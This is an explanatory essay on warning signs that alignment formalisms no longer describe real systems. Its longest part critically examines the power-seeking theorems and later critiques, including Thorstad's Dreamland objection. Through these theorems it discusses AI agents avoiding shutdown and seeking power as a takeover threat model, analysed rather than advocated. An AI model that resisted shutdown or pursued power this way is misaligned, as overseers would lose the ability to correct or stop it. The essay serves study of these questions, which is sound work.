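# Warning signs that a formal model in AI alignment has stopped describing real systems

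## What an alignment formalism is supposed to describe

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their designers and users want. Much of the work is experimental, and involves training models, testing them and examining their internals. Researchers also write mathematical definitions of an agent, a goal or an overseer and prove theorems from them, hoping to learn about systems that are too complicated to analyse directly or that nobody has built yet. Economists and physicists use much the same method. One known problem with it is that researchers can keep producing valid proofs after the mathematics has stopped describing any real system. Insiders can find this hard to notice because the theorems look the same whether or not they apply to anything real.

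A *formalism* is a set of mathematical definitions, and the theorems that follow from them, that someone offers as a model of a *target*. The target may be a class of real systems, such as language models that learn from human ratings, or an informal concept, such as "goal" or "information". Every formalism also contains *idealizations*, which are simplifications that its makers know are false of the target but adopt because the mathematics would otherwise be intractable. Alignment theory often assumes unlimited computing power, for example. Idealizations are not defects in themselves, since physics students learn a good deal about real slopes from frictionless ones, but they do harm when a conclusion depends on the false assumption.

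### A robot with a battery

Many alignment formalisms start from the *Markov decision process*, a standard model of step-by-step choice. For example, a cleaning robot has a battery that is either full or low, and every minute it can clean or recharge. Cleaning on a full battery earns 1 point and leaves the battery low. Cleaning on a low battery also earns 1 point, but half the time the battery dies and the robot stays off for good. Recharging earns nothing and fills the battery.

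That is a complete Markov decision process. It has states (full, low, off), actions, and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that nothing before the present state matters. The process also has a *reward function*, which assigns points to actions. A *policy* names an action for every state; with two working states and two actions, this robot has four possible policies. The *optimal policy* is the one with the highest expected total reward. Because that total could otherwise grow forever, theorists usually multiply each later minute's reward by a discount factor below 1.

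With a discount factor of 0.9, "clean when full, recharge when low" is worth about 5.3 points starting from a full battery, and "always clean" is worth about 2.6, so the optimal robot recharges when low. With a discount factor of 0.5, the figures are 1.3 and 1.7, so the optimal robot keeps cleaning until its battery is flat. The optimal policy changes at a discount factor of about 0.73.

The main result reversed between the two calculations because the theorist picked a different number, though the hardware stayed the same. A real robot also follows whatever policy its training produced, which may be far from optimal. The claim that "optimal robots protect their batteries" is therefore true or false inside the model, but we can infer little from it about an actual robot until someone accounts for both the choice of number and the difference between the trained and optimal policies.

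### Three jobs, three standards

People build formalisms for different purposes, and a fair complaint about one can be beside the point for another.

The most familiar job of an alignment formalism is to predict behaviour. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) models flattery and deception by language models as the rational choices of an agent with a wrong world model, and derives the conditions under which each behaviour should appear. Behavioural experiments on six model families, including GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, reproduced the predicted patterns. These patterns did not fit the standard Nash equilibrium, which assumes that agents hold correct world models. This is the right kind of evidence for a predictive formalism, although Nash equilibrium is a rather easy baseline to beat. Many other explanations for flattery, such as training that rewards agreement, do not assume correct world models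 either. A predictive formalism can sometimes be wrong, but it has to forecast better than the alternatives people would actually use.

A formal guarantee applies to a real system only if the formalism's assumptions hold for that system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes three components of such a guarantee: a world model of how the AI system's surroundings behave, a safety specification stating the property the system must have, and a verifier that produces a proof or a probability bound that the system meets the specification *relative to the world model*. For example, suppose the model of a cleaning robot assumes that cleaning takes its battery from full to low and recharging takes it back to full. A robot that cleans when full and recharges when low then provably never reaches the "off" state. The proof gives no assurance about a robot with a worn battery that sometimes dies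 from full. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise says that formal verification gives complete certainty given its assumptions, but that current methods cannot yet give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave.

A guarantee should be judged by whether its assumptions hold wherever people rely on it. Their average accuracy hardly matters. For example, an engineer can soundly design a bridge by assuming that every lorry on it is fully loaded, even though that assumption predicts traffic poorly. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* accordingly requires a world model detailed enough for the specification and the setting, but not a complete one. For alignment as a whole, most of the difficulty is in the specification. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy that a model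 learns from. This gap can close in mathematics, which is exceptional because people can specify correctness exactly and check it independently. In ordinary programming, a model's code can pass every test the model receives and still have a bug on an input that nobody tried. According to the same paper, as of October 2026 alignment research still lacked a general theory of this gap that yields useful guarantees.

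The remaining job is *deconfusion*, a term from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long worked on a mathematical theory of agents. In MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares describes it as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gives the example of infinity. Around 1700, even the best mathematicians had no good answer to a child's puzzle about what happens when one subtracts infinity from both sides of "8 plus infinity equals infinity". Georg Cantor's theory supplied an answer two centuries later. In his theory, two collections have the same size if their members pair off exactly, so adding eight members to an endless list leaves its size unchanged. Subtraction of infinite sizes has no general definition, so the subtraction in the puzzle is illegitimate. Cantor's definitions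 succeeded because people who use them stop contradicting themselves while still talking about recognisably the same thing, even though the definitions can't be used to predict an experiment or certify a machine.

Deconfusion is probably the easiest of the three jobs to claim and the hardest to check. MIRI acknowledged this difficulty, writing that outsiders would for the moment have to judge its progress mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. Whether that is good enough has long been disputed. A theorist whose formalism has failed to predict anything can also always claim that it clarified a concept.

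Mixing up the jobs has confused the debate about MIRI's programme. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, found four reasons people had given for it, which partly conflict. The most modest is that the work has some incidental use. A stronger one is deconfusion. The other two are special cases of deconfusion that require a precise theory. "Precise specification" needs a theory good enough to build at least one AI system that its makers understand, while "prediction" needs a theory that works on any AI system, including opaque ones produced by methods the theorist did not choose. Rice and Manheim found critics who seemed to attack MIRI for failing at prediction, but no MIRI researcher who had promised it. The one safety researcher they name who had explicitly taken on that goal, John Wentworth, was speaking for himself.

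Rice and Manheim's paper also applies to idealizations. Programmers call an abstraction "leaky" when details it was supposed to hide still affect the outcome. Rice and Manheim point out that each leaky abstraction amounts to an assumption that nothing critical was left out. A theory that reaches real systems through several layers of abstraction depends on all of those assumptions holding at once. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, makes the same complaint about deconfusion that doesn't produce a precise theory, saying that too many steps lie between the clearer concept and a safer machine.

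The first step in assessing a formalism, before reading its theorems, is to write down its target and its job. For example, the target might be household robots that learn by trial and error, and the job might be to predict whether they learn to recharge. This is enough to show that a theorem about optimal policies leaves a gap, because the robots may not learn an optimal policy. It also makes it harder for critics and defenders to change the job partway through the argument.

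### Two ways to measure information

A formula meant to capture a concept may fit it only in the cases its author had in mind. The alignment researcher John Wentworth illustrates this with an invented story in *What's So Bad About Ad-Hoc Mathematical Definitions?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Early in the twentieth century, engineers at Bell Telephone have to build a secure line for the military. The signal that an eavesdropper can see, Y, must contain no information about the secret message, X. The engineers need a measure of how much information one variable contains about another, and the statistician Karl Pearson offers the square of his correlation coefficient. It is zero when neither variable contains information about the other, reaches one only when the variables determine each other, is the same in both directions, and is easy to calculate. The engineers design for zero correlation,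 and a few years later a colonel reports that the enemy has been reading the messages.

For example, suppose a message X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an eavesdropper sees Y = X². The average of X is 0, and so is the average of XY, which is the average of X³, so the correlation between X and Y is zero. But an eavesdropper who sees Y = 0 knows the message, and one who sees Y = 1 can rule out one of the three messages.

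Claude Shannon's *mutual information* measures the leak as the average number of bits a sender saves in communicating X when the receiver already knows Y. Without Y, communicating one of three equally likely messages takes log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. With Y, the receiver already knows the message a third of the time, and the other two thirds of the time needs 1 bit to tell which of two messages it was. That averages about 0.667 bits, a saving of about 0.918 bits.

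One explanation for the engineers' mistake is that they took a zero on Pearson's measure to mean there was no information, when all they knew was that no information gives a zero. Wentworth's more general explanation is that other measures share the properties that recommended squared correlation. The squared correlation between e^X and e^Y has them too, but in the three-message case it is about 0.07 instead of 0, so the two measures disagree about whether the line leaks. If one accepts Shannon's argument about saved bits, however, only his formula fits. Wentworth compares the arguments for a definition to a set of equations and the definition to their solution, an analogy he owes to another alignment researcher, Adam Shimi. If the equations have many solutions, whoever picks one has a proxy, and there is little reason to expect it to behave like the concept in cases nobody has checked, which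 are the cases an eavesdropper looks for.

The engineers could have kept correlation and also required functions of X and Y, such as the square of X and the sine of Y, to be uncorrelated. Each added requirement would rule out only one kind of dependence. To rule out every kind, they would need every function of X to be uncorrelated with every function of Y, which is equivalent to zero mutual information.

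Wentworth accepts that a concept need not have a single correct formula. Sometimes intuition fits a whole family of measures, in which case the mathematics should describe the same family. He rejects choosing one member arbitrarily and expecting everything people believe about the concept to be true of it.

Another complaint is that mutual information ignores how close a piece of knowledge brings someone to the true value. Someone who learns that a number from 1 to 10 is odd gains exactly one bit, and so does someone who learns that it is 5 or less. If the number is the height of a wall and the person needs a ladder, only the second bit is useful. This hardly matters for secrecy, since the line should leak neither bit, but mutual information alone can't measure how *useful* a piece of knowledge is. The same formula can therefore fit one target and miss another with the same everyday name.

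### When the reader has limited computing power

Mutual information can capture information that correlation misses, but it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, so it can also include information that no real reader could extract. Cryptographic hash functions provide an example. They scramble their input so thoroughly that no known method recovers it faster than guessing. If someone computes 256-bit hashes of a random 128-bit number X and of X + 1, then deletes X, either hash almost certainly determines X and therefore the other hash. The two hashes share about 128 bits of mutual information, but nobody can use any of it without trying something like 2^128 inputs.

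How much this matters depends on what the measure is used for. For a guarantee of secrecy, the error is on the safe side, because a line with zero mutual information is secure against every reader, however powerful. But that standard rules out practically all the encryption people use, which relies on computational difficulty. It does permit the one-time pad, whose key must be as long as the message. Outside the hash example, Shannon's measure gives exactly how fast data can be sent reliably through a noisy channel over many uses.

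Classical information theory is a poor guide to what a learning system can get out of its data. It implies that no deterministic computation can add information. Yet DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman play from the rules of the game and practice against itself. By the classical theory it learned next to nothing, although its weights take up megabytes. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to the assumption of unlimited computation and proposes a replacement. It sets a time limit and, among all the programs that can model the data within that limit, selects the one that minimizes the sum of two quantities: its own length in bits and the expected number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. The program's length is the *epiplexity* of the data, the structure that an observer with that much time can extract. The expected encoding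 length is the *time-bounded entropy*, which looks like noise to that observer.

The new definitions handle the cryptographic cases. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from true randomness. If the seed has k bits and the output has n, Shannon's entropy stays at k however large n is. Finzi and colleagues proved that for a reader limited to polynomial time, the entropy is very nearly n, with almost no structure to learn. They also proved that the order in which the reader meets the data matters for functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, so a time-limited reader can learn more about the output from the input than about the input from the output. Symmetry was one of the "sensible properties" in Pearson's favour, and Shannon's measure has it too, but it depends on an idealized reader with no time limit.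 The intuitions that guide a definition can therefore contain an idealization that nobody noticed.

Finzi and colleagues tested the idea by training language models on the output of three cellular automata, simple rules that repeatedly update a row of cells. Estimated epiplexity was low for a rule that produces repetitive patterns and for one that produces apparent chaos. It was high for a rule that produces complex but partly predictable patterns, where the models kept improving as they received more computation. An earlier repair, V-entropy, had limited the time for *using* a model of the data but not the time for *finding* it, which makes it a poor match for training runs that cost money.

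A gap remains between what the theorems prove and the data they are meant to describe. The proofs assume that suitable one-way functions exist. For data rich in structure, they show that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's size, while some natural data show much faster, power-law growth. The faster of the two estimation methods, which estimates epiplexity from the area under a training curve, depends on a heuristic step, and the more rigorous one typically takes two to ten times as long. Finzi and colleagues add that a high score does not guarantee better results on any particular task. Still, the repair addressed the exact assumption that had failed and produced a measurable quantity.

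### Falling for the definition

Adam Shimi, who came to alignment from theoretical computer science, described two traps that can lead careful people into the Bell engineers' problem, in an August 2021 essay indexed on LessWrong's *Deconfusion* page. He wrote that formal work feels more like real research than talking does, especially when the talking goes badly.

The trap Shimi calls obsessive formalization starts with a hurried definition. The researcher is so relieved to be doing mathematics again that they study the definition itself, and nobody goes back to check whether it fits the concept. Shimi's example is his own work on *goal-directedness*, the degree to which a system's behaviour aims at some goal. He had published formulas for it under the name "sufficient statistics", which in statistics means that nothing else in the data is relevant to the question. One formula measured how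 badly a candidate goal explains a policy. At each step, it subtracted the value of the action the policy chose from the value of the best available action, then divided the difference by the value of the best action. The score was the average over all steps.

Wentworth objected that one can add a constant to all the values without changing which actions the goal favours. If the best action is worth 10 and the chosen one 8, the formula gives 0.2. Adding 90 to both values changes the result to 0.02, so the same goal appears to explain the same policy ten times better. Wentworth thought the problem went beyond this formula, because nothing in Shimi's argument ruled out dozens of alternatives. Shimi at first defended the exercise by saying that a definite claim gives people something to examine, which is fair, since that is how the fault was found. He then agreed with Wentworth, and in the essay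 he lists the episode among his own mistakes, along with a whole post arguing that he did not need to look at applications of the concept.

Later work has not settled on the right formula for goal-directedness. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) defined a measure for Markov decision processes and causal models that scores a system relative to a given utility function or a class of them. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) examined both behavioural tests and searches for goals inside a model, and concluded that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If they are right, Shimi's equations may have no unique solution however carefully anyone writes them, and the mistake would be choosing goal-directedness as the thing to formalise.

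The other trap Shimi describes is judging a formalism by the standards of mathematics. Mathematicians admire elegance, but an elegant model that drops a crucial detail of the concept is a worse model of it. They also value generality, but restating a problem for every topological space adds nothing if the problem only involves ordinary Euclidean space. Advanced mathematics impresses people too, but most of the formal clarifications in alignment that Shimi admired needed only graphs, probability distributions and a little geometry. He allows one possible exception, infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning under uncertainty that uses measure theory and functional analysis. His advice is meant for people with his kind of training. He thinks philosophers and social scientists should mostly build more formal models than they do.

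Neither trap is visible in the proofs, which may be flawless, so an outsider has to look elsewhere. People have proposed four *warning signs*, observable features of a research programme that may indicate its formalism no longer describes the target: results that nobody can translate back into claims about the target, problems that exist only inside the model, a growing series of patches, and the lack of any empirical test. A *false alarm* occurs when a formalism shows these signs but still describes its target well, as sometimes happens.

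## Translating a theorem back into a claim about a real system

*Translation* means restating a formal result as a claim about the target, with a real counterpart for every formal term. People often skip it because the formal terms look like ordinary English. A paper defines "power", "most" or "shutdown" in symbols, and readers remember the theorem with the everyday meanings. Anyone who wants to know what a theorem supports can go through five steps:

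1. State the theorem exactly, including its conditions.
2. Pair each formal term with something in the target, and note which pairings are loose.
3. Write down the sentence about real systems that the theorem supports under those pairings.
4. Compare it with the sentence people use when they cite the theorem.
5. Describe the same situation in another way that is equally fair, and check whether the conclusion survives.

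The check on redescription is probably the least familiar. Suppose a modeller divides a robot's battery charge into two levels, and her model predicts that the robot will recharge. When she divides the same charge into ten levels, the model predicts that it won't. The battery is the same in both cases, so the prediction is an *artifact*, meaning it comes from how the modeller set up the formalism and has no counterpart in the target system.

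### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that agents with very different goals would share some subgoals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. This idea is called *instrumental convergence*. Sceptics answered that people were projecting human instincts onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to clarify the dispute with mathematics.

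A small example illustrates most of the theorem. A robot starts at the front door of a house and can't stay there. It can either press an off-switch, which turns it off permanently, or enter the hall. Once inside, it can't return to the door, but it can move freely between the hall, the kitchen and the study, or stay in any of them. It receives some reward per minute in each room, and also while it is off.

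Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. In symbols,

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount factor, R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V*(s) is the highest expected total reward that any policy can collect starting from s. E is the average over reward functions drawn from a stated distribution. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

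Suppose each reward is an independent random number, spread evenly between 0 and 1. A robot that is off collects the same reward every minute, so the power of the off state is the average of a single reward, 1/2. A robot in the hall can go to whichever room has the highest reward, and the highest of three random rewards averages 3/4. An action *seeks power* relative to another if it leads to states with more power on average. Going into the house therefore seeks power relative to switching off.

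"Most" also has a technical meaning. Turner and colleagues count a statement as true for "most" reward functions if, for every list of rewards, at least as many ways of assigning them to states favour the statement as oppose it, so an exact tie counts. For example, rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 can be assigned to the off state and the three rooms in 24 ways. A robot maximising long-run reward should go to whichever state has the 0.9 and stay there. Switching off is therefore best in the 6 assignments that give the 0.9 to the off state, and going in is best in the other 18.

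Such statements are proved by swapping rewards. If switching off is best under some arrangement of rewards, exchanging the rewards of the off state and the kitchen makes going to the kitchen best. Two different arrangements never become the same one after the exchange, so at least as many arrangements favour going to the kitchen as favour switching off.

The general result on keeping options open applies the same exchange to whole courses of action. Suppose that everything an agent could do after action A has a matching copy among the things it could do after action B, and that the agent can reach the states involved only by taking A or B. Then B is optimal for most reward functions, at every discount factor. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments contain such exact copies, so they also prove a version for agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. For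 these agents, only the places where they could end up matter. They tend not to end up in any one resting state if others are available, so they tend to avoid shutdown, which is a state they cannot leave. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it optimal not to run straight into a ghost, because a player who survives can reach thousands of other endings.

The theorem's conditions matter even within the mathematics. An appendix to the paper describes an agent that can go north, where it can reach three resting places, or north-east, where it can reach only two of those three. With random rewards, going north leads to more power (3/4 against 2/3), yet it is optimal only a third of the time, because going north-east reaches the two shared places sooner. Chance can also prevent the exact match between sets of futures that the theorem requires. If Pac-Man's ghosts move at random,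 no policy can guarantee one particular final screen, so the futures open to a surviving player contain no exact copy of a game that ends immediately. Turner and colleagues left near-matches of this kind to later work.

### Pairing the terms

Each term in the theorem has an obvious candidate in a real robot, and most of the candidates fit loosely.

| Term in the theorem | Candidate in a real system | Where the pairing is loose |
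|---|---|---|
| State | A complete situation, with everything that affects what happens next | The modeller decides how finely to divide situations |
| Reward function | Whatever the trained system is trying to bring about | Training uses rewards, but the system may learn a different goal, or nothing much like a goal |
| Optimal policy | The behaviour that training produced | Training rarely finds the best policy |
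| Rearranged rewards | Another goal the system might have had | Training may make some goals far likelier than others |
| Shutdown state | The system after someone presses the off-switch | People can switch real machines back on |
| Power | Ability to achieve goals drawn from a stated distribution | It need not involve any control over people |

Under these pairings, the theorem supports roughly this claim: in a fully observed environment with the right symmetries, where being off is one permanent condition and staying on leads to several others, a perfect optimiser would avoid the off-switch under at least half of the ways of rearranging its rewards.

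People who worry about AI takeover need a claim more like "advanced AI systems will probably resist shutdown and take power from humans". To get from the theorem to that claim, they have to replace a perfect optimiser with a trained system, a count of arrangements with a probability, and an agent that stays switched on with one that disempowers people.

Turner and colleagues acknowledged much of this gap. They wrote that real tasks are often only partly observable, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. In a footnote, they conceded that some arrangements of the rewards may be more likely than others in practice. They presented the step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources at others' expense as a conjecture. The paper's title makes it easy to cite the paper as proof of the stronger claim, but doing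 so goes beyond what they claimed.

### The Dreamland problem

The example of the robot at the door is also a convenient way to test redescription. If the rewards are still independent and random, and the discount factor is close to 1, the rewards the robot collects on the way hardly count. It should therefore go to whichever of the four places where it can remain has the highest reward. Being switched off is one of the four, and each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so switching off is best with probability 1/4.

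If the engineer replaces the off state with nine harmless standby states, the robot can move freely among them but can never leave them, and in each one it does something idle. Nine of the twelve places where it could end up are now standby states, so going into standby is best with probability 9/12. With *m* standby states and *k* rooms, the probability is m/(m + k). Before the change, the robot avoided the switch three times out of four. By the same reasoning, it now goes into standby three times out of four, even though the engineer hasn't made it any more obedient and standby is about as good as off for the owner.

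In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) calls a network of states like this Dreamland and suggests that the agent might spend its time there counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorem on keeping options open implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions. Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two unattractive replies.

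One could accept that most artificial agents would go to Dreamland and stay. The danger would then have an easy technical fix, because designers would only need to build a Dreamland and tell their systems about it. It is hard to imagine an engineer relying on this, which suggests that few people treat these counts as forecasts.

Alternatively, defenders can say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are much alike and would value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this. But an agent that groups nine idle states together might also group many of the states in which it stays on. The argument that the agent would avoid shutdown relies on the number of states, which would then be a poor guide to what the agent will do.

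A modeller can just as easily change the number of states in which the robot stays on. If she also records whether the lamp in each room is on, and the robot can work the lamps, the three rooms become six states. The probability that switching off is best then falls from 1/4 to 1/7, although the house and the robot are unchanged.

The theorems are partly protected against this objection because they compare futures that an agent can choose between, and a robot that is off can't choose anything. Suppose the modeller splits the off state into nine equally likely versions that the robot can't control, such as nine patterns in which dust might settle on it. The value of switching off is then the average of nine random numbers, which is seldom very high, so the probability that switching off is best falls to 5/36, or about 14%. Relabelling the off state therefore doesn't reverse the result, and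 Dreamland reverses it only by giving the agent real choices.

The agent may not care about those choices. A robot that wants clean floors has no reason to prefer one kind of standby to another, or a lit kitchen to a dark one. Assigning independent random rewards to the states assumes that the agent might care about every distinction the modeller draws. The figure of 3/4 is therefore an artifact of how finely the modeller divided the states. It is safer to claim only that an agent has more ways to get what it wants if it can still act than if it can't.

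### Premise shifting

Thorstad's other two objections concern the terms "power" and "most". He calls one *premise shifting*, meaning that the theorems establish a different premise from the one the argument for catastrophe needs.

Thorstad separates several claims that are often called instrumental convergence. The first is that certain things, such as money, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents will pursue those things. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because agents have more than one goal. Thorstad could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe needs an even stronger claim, that many agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity.

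The theorems are mostly about shutdown. Thorstad writes that, in the argument for catastrophe, shutdown avoidance most naturally answers the objection that people could simply switch off a system that was trying to take over. This answer matters only if the system is trying to take over, and instrumental convergence was supposed to establish that it would be.

One could try to close the gap by arguing that an agent that wants to keep its options open will grab resources and stop people from interfering. Thorstad replies that getting rid of people might itself close off options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with, a point he attributes to another philosopher, J. Dmitri Gallow. He adds that liking to have options is much weaker than being willing to cause a catastrophe to preserve them.

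In the theorems, "power" means the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are, so an agent can seek it for a benign purpose, such as saving whales. An earlier version of the critique, Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), adds that an agent could even seek power in this sense by shutting itself down, if it regarded shutdown as the best outcome. The definition does allow this, and Turner and colleagues point out that if the only reward function under consideration rewards being off and nothing else, the off state has the greatest possible power.

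How much premise shifting matters depends on the claim someone wants to support. It is a serious problem for someone citing the theorems as evidence of a coming takeover. No premise has shifted for an engineer who only wants to know whether an off-switch will keep working, because shutdown avoidance is what directly concerns her.

### Permuted values

Thorstad calls his remaining objection the *motivational inertness* of permuted values. A robot acts on the values it has, so we can't directly infer what it will do from the fact that it would have behaved differently if the same values had been attached to different outcomes.

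Thorstad gives the example of choosing between helping an old lady across the street, robbing her, blackmailing her and murdering her, which he values at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign these values to the four actions, and 18 of them give the highest value to a crime, the same proportion in which the robot at the door avoided its switch. Nobody would conclude that Thorstad is three-quarters likely to commit a crime, or even that he was lucky to turn out law-abiding. Adding more crimes to the list would raise the proportion without making him more dangerous.

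The 2024 version sets out two ways to read the count. If the count describes one agent with fixed values, it has no bearing on behaviour, because the agent's calculation already includes its uncertainty about rewards. If it describes the agents that designers might have produced, it is relevant only if training could easily have produced the rearranged values. Turner and colleagues' theorems contain no model of training, so they can't show whether it could. They address the question informally, saying that designers usually try to specify a good reward function but may find it hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

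The real disagreement is about that difficulty. The example of the old lady doesn't resolve it, and the count of permutations doesn't support either side. Thorstad's upbringing gave him decent values somewhat reliably, and alignment researchers are working on whether training does the same for an AI system. Thorstad expects that a superintelligent system would need far less than perfect moral learning to see that switching itself off is better than disempowering humanity. As evidence that language models understand such things, he reports asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. This shows that the model can recognise a terrible plan when someone describes it, but not what it would do while pursuing a goal over many steps.

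Thorstad's lessons about method are close to the procedure above. He asks people who predict power-seeking to say what they mean by power, and then show how power in that sense leads to disempowerment. He also doubts that anyone can reach a strong conclusion about AI systems while assuming almost nothing about them, and thinks a successful argument will need substantive premises about a system's architecture, capacity to learn and training.

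Gallow considers an ideally rational agent whose desires we know little about, and finds two opposing biases. An early choice that keeps options open is part of more possible plans, which favours it. But those plans also leave more to chance, which counts against them. Gallow writes that he has no idea which bias will be stronger in a particular decision. Counting the plans more carefully wouldn't settle this, because the answer depends on facts about the agent and its situation that the count leaves out.

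### Repairing the translation

The best defence of the 2021 theorems is that they solve a relaxed version of the problem. If even a perfect optimiser in a tiny environment had shown no tendency to avoid shutdown, the informal argument would have looked doubtful. Once researchers understand the simple case, they can ask which of its idealisations matter. Turner and colleagues expected later work to translate the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. (The alignment researcher Richard Ngo disputed the value of starting with optimal agents, and Turner later conceded that this focus was misleading.) Two papers attempted the next step, and each repairs a different pairing in the table.

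In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replaced the assumption of optimality with *retargetability*. Roughly, a way of making decisions is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever its settings lead it to the first set, rearranging those settings would lead it to the second.

In the Pac-Man example, the player can die, reach a cherry or reach an apple. If death has utility 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, a player who maximises utility chooses death. If death swaps utilities with either fruit, the player survives. A player can also be retargetable without maximising utility. One who follows a number from 1 to 6 and dies only if it is 1 is retargetable, and survives on five of the six settings. The theorem doesn't apply to a player who chooses death on every setting, because that player is not retargetable. If there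 are *n* suitable rearrangements that never produce the same result, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to the second set of outcomes (here, survival) as to the first (death). This ratio is more informative than the original "most", which a tie could satisfy.

Retargetability matches real AI development better than optimality does, because engineers do redirect training by changing the reward. Turner and Tadepalli apply the concept to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are rare and hard to reach. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so an agent that can reach them and chooses its final screen by reward will leave the room under most reward functions. DQN, an early deep learning algorithm for playing games, explores too poorly to leave the first room whatever the reward, so it isn't retargetable in this way. Go-Explore, a later algorithm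 designed to explore widely, probably is. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce power-seeking agents.

The extension largely fixes the pairing for "optimal policy", but it does nothing to fix the pairing between rearranged rewards and goals a system might really have had. The tendency in the paper's title is a tendency across settings, while a developer uses one setting, which she has chosen for a reason. The Dreamland example also still applies, because with nine standby states and three rooms, at least three times as many settings send a retargetable agent into standby as into a room. Turner and Tadepalli also call it speculation that different rewards during training give an agent different internal goals, and Thorstad replied in 2024 that this step needs its own argument.

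In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) address the rearranged rewards. For an agent that has learned a goal in training, they define the *training-compatible goals* as all the reward functions under which its behaviour in training was optimal. Training does not constrain the rewards of states the agent never visited, so rearranging those rewards still gives a training-compatible goal.

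The agent then enters a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Shutting down leads to a state that gives its reward once, while carrying on gives access to *n* states that the agent could revisit indefinitely. If a goal makes shutdown best, swapping the shutdown reward with the reward for any of the *n* other states produces a goal under which the agent carries on, provided that the discount factor is high enough. At least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals therefore lead it to avoid shutdown, which is at least 3/4 when there are three such states.

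This is the most direct reply to the charge of motivational inertness. The rearranged rewards now correspond to something real, the goals that training failed to rule out. Such goals have appeared in practice. Researchers trained an agent to play the game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

But Krakovna and Kramar list several assumptions they need to get from a count of goals to a likely behaviour. They assume that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set, with every goal equally likely. CoinRun is evidence against this, because the agent learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin had always been in training, rather than acquiring an arbitrary preference about unfamiliar levels. If training favours simple or familiar goals, the proportion n/(n + 1) no longer gives a probability.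 They also assume that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training. This would usually be false for a household robot, which can still go back to the kitchen after it meets something strange.

The proof also assumes that the agent acts optimally for the goal it has learned, an idealization that Turner and Tadepalli had removed. And it depends on shutdown being a single state. If the designers replace that state with nine connected standby states, the same exchange of rewards favours standby.

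Neither paper therefore supports a numerical forecast about real systems. Together they support a more cautious claim than the popular one: if training leaves open what a capable system wants in unfamiliar situations, its good behaviour in training is weak evidence that it will accept shutdown in those situations. An engineer could act on this claim without believing any of the fractions.

### What remains after a translation fails

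A theorem stays true even when its translation fails. The results of Turner and colleagues hold in every environment that meets their conditions, and Dreamland is an application of one of those results. The translation can also fail only in part. The robot at the door has no instincts, yet it avoids the switch whenever one of the rooms gives more reward. This refutes some people's suggestion that only a machine with human-like instincts would avoid being switched off. A single example is enough to refute it, however one counts reward functions. The theorems therefore helped clear up a confusion, even though they fall short as predictions.

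The informal claim may also be true for reasons unrelated to the theorems. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) agrees with Thorstad that the existing theorems give the claim only limited support, because they assume so much about the agent's goals and environment. He rebuilds the argument for any agent that maximises expected utility over final outcomes, and concludes that the claim contains "at least an element of truth". His version still treats the agent's utilities as equally likely under any rearrangement, so someone has to decide what counts as one outcome. He also proves that in many situations no suitable notion of power can rank all of an agent's options, which limits how much anyone can predict from the claim.

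Tarsney expects better predictions for agents that have a real chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An option that gives an agent absolute power lets it bring about any outcome, so that option is at least as good as every alternative for every possible goal. This argument doesn't rely on counting, so Dreamland doesn't affect it. But it assumes that the agent cares only about final outcomes, and Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank shows that people also care about how they achieve them.

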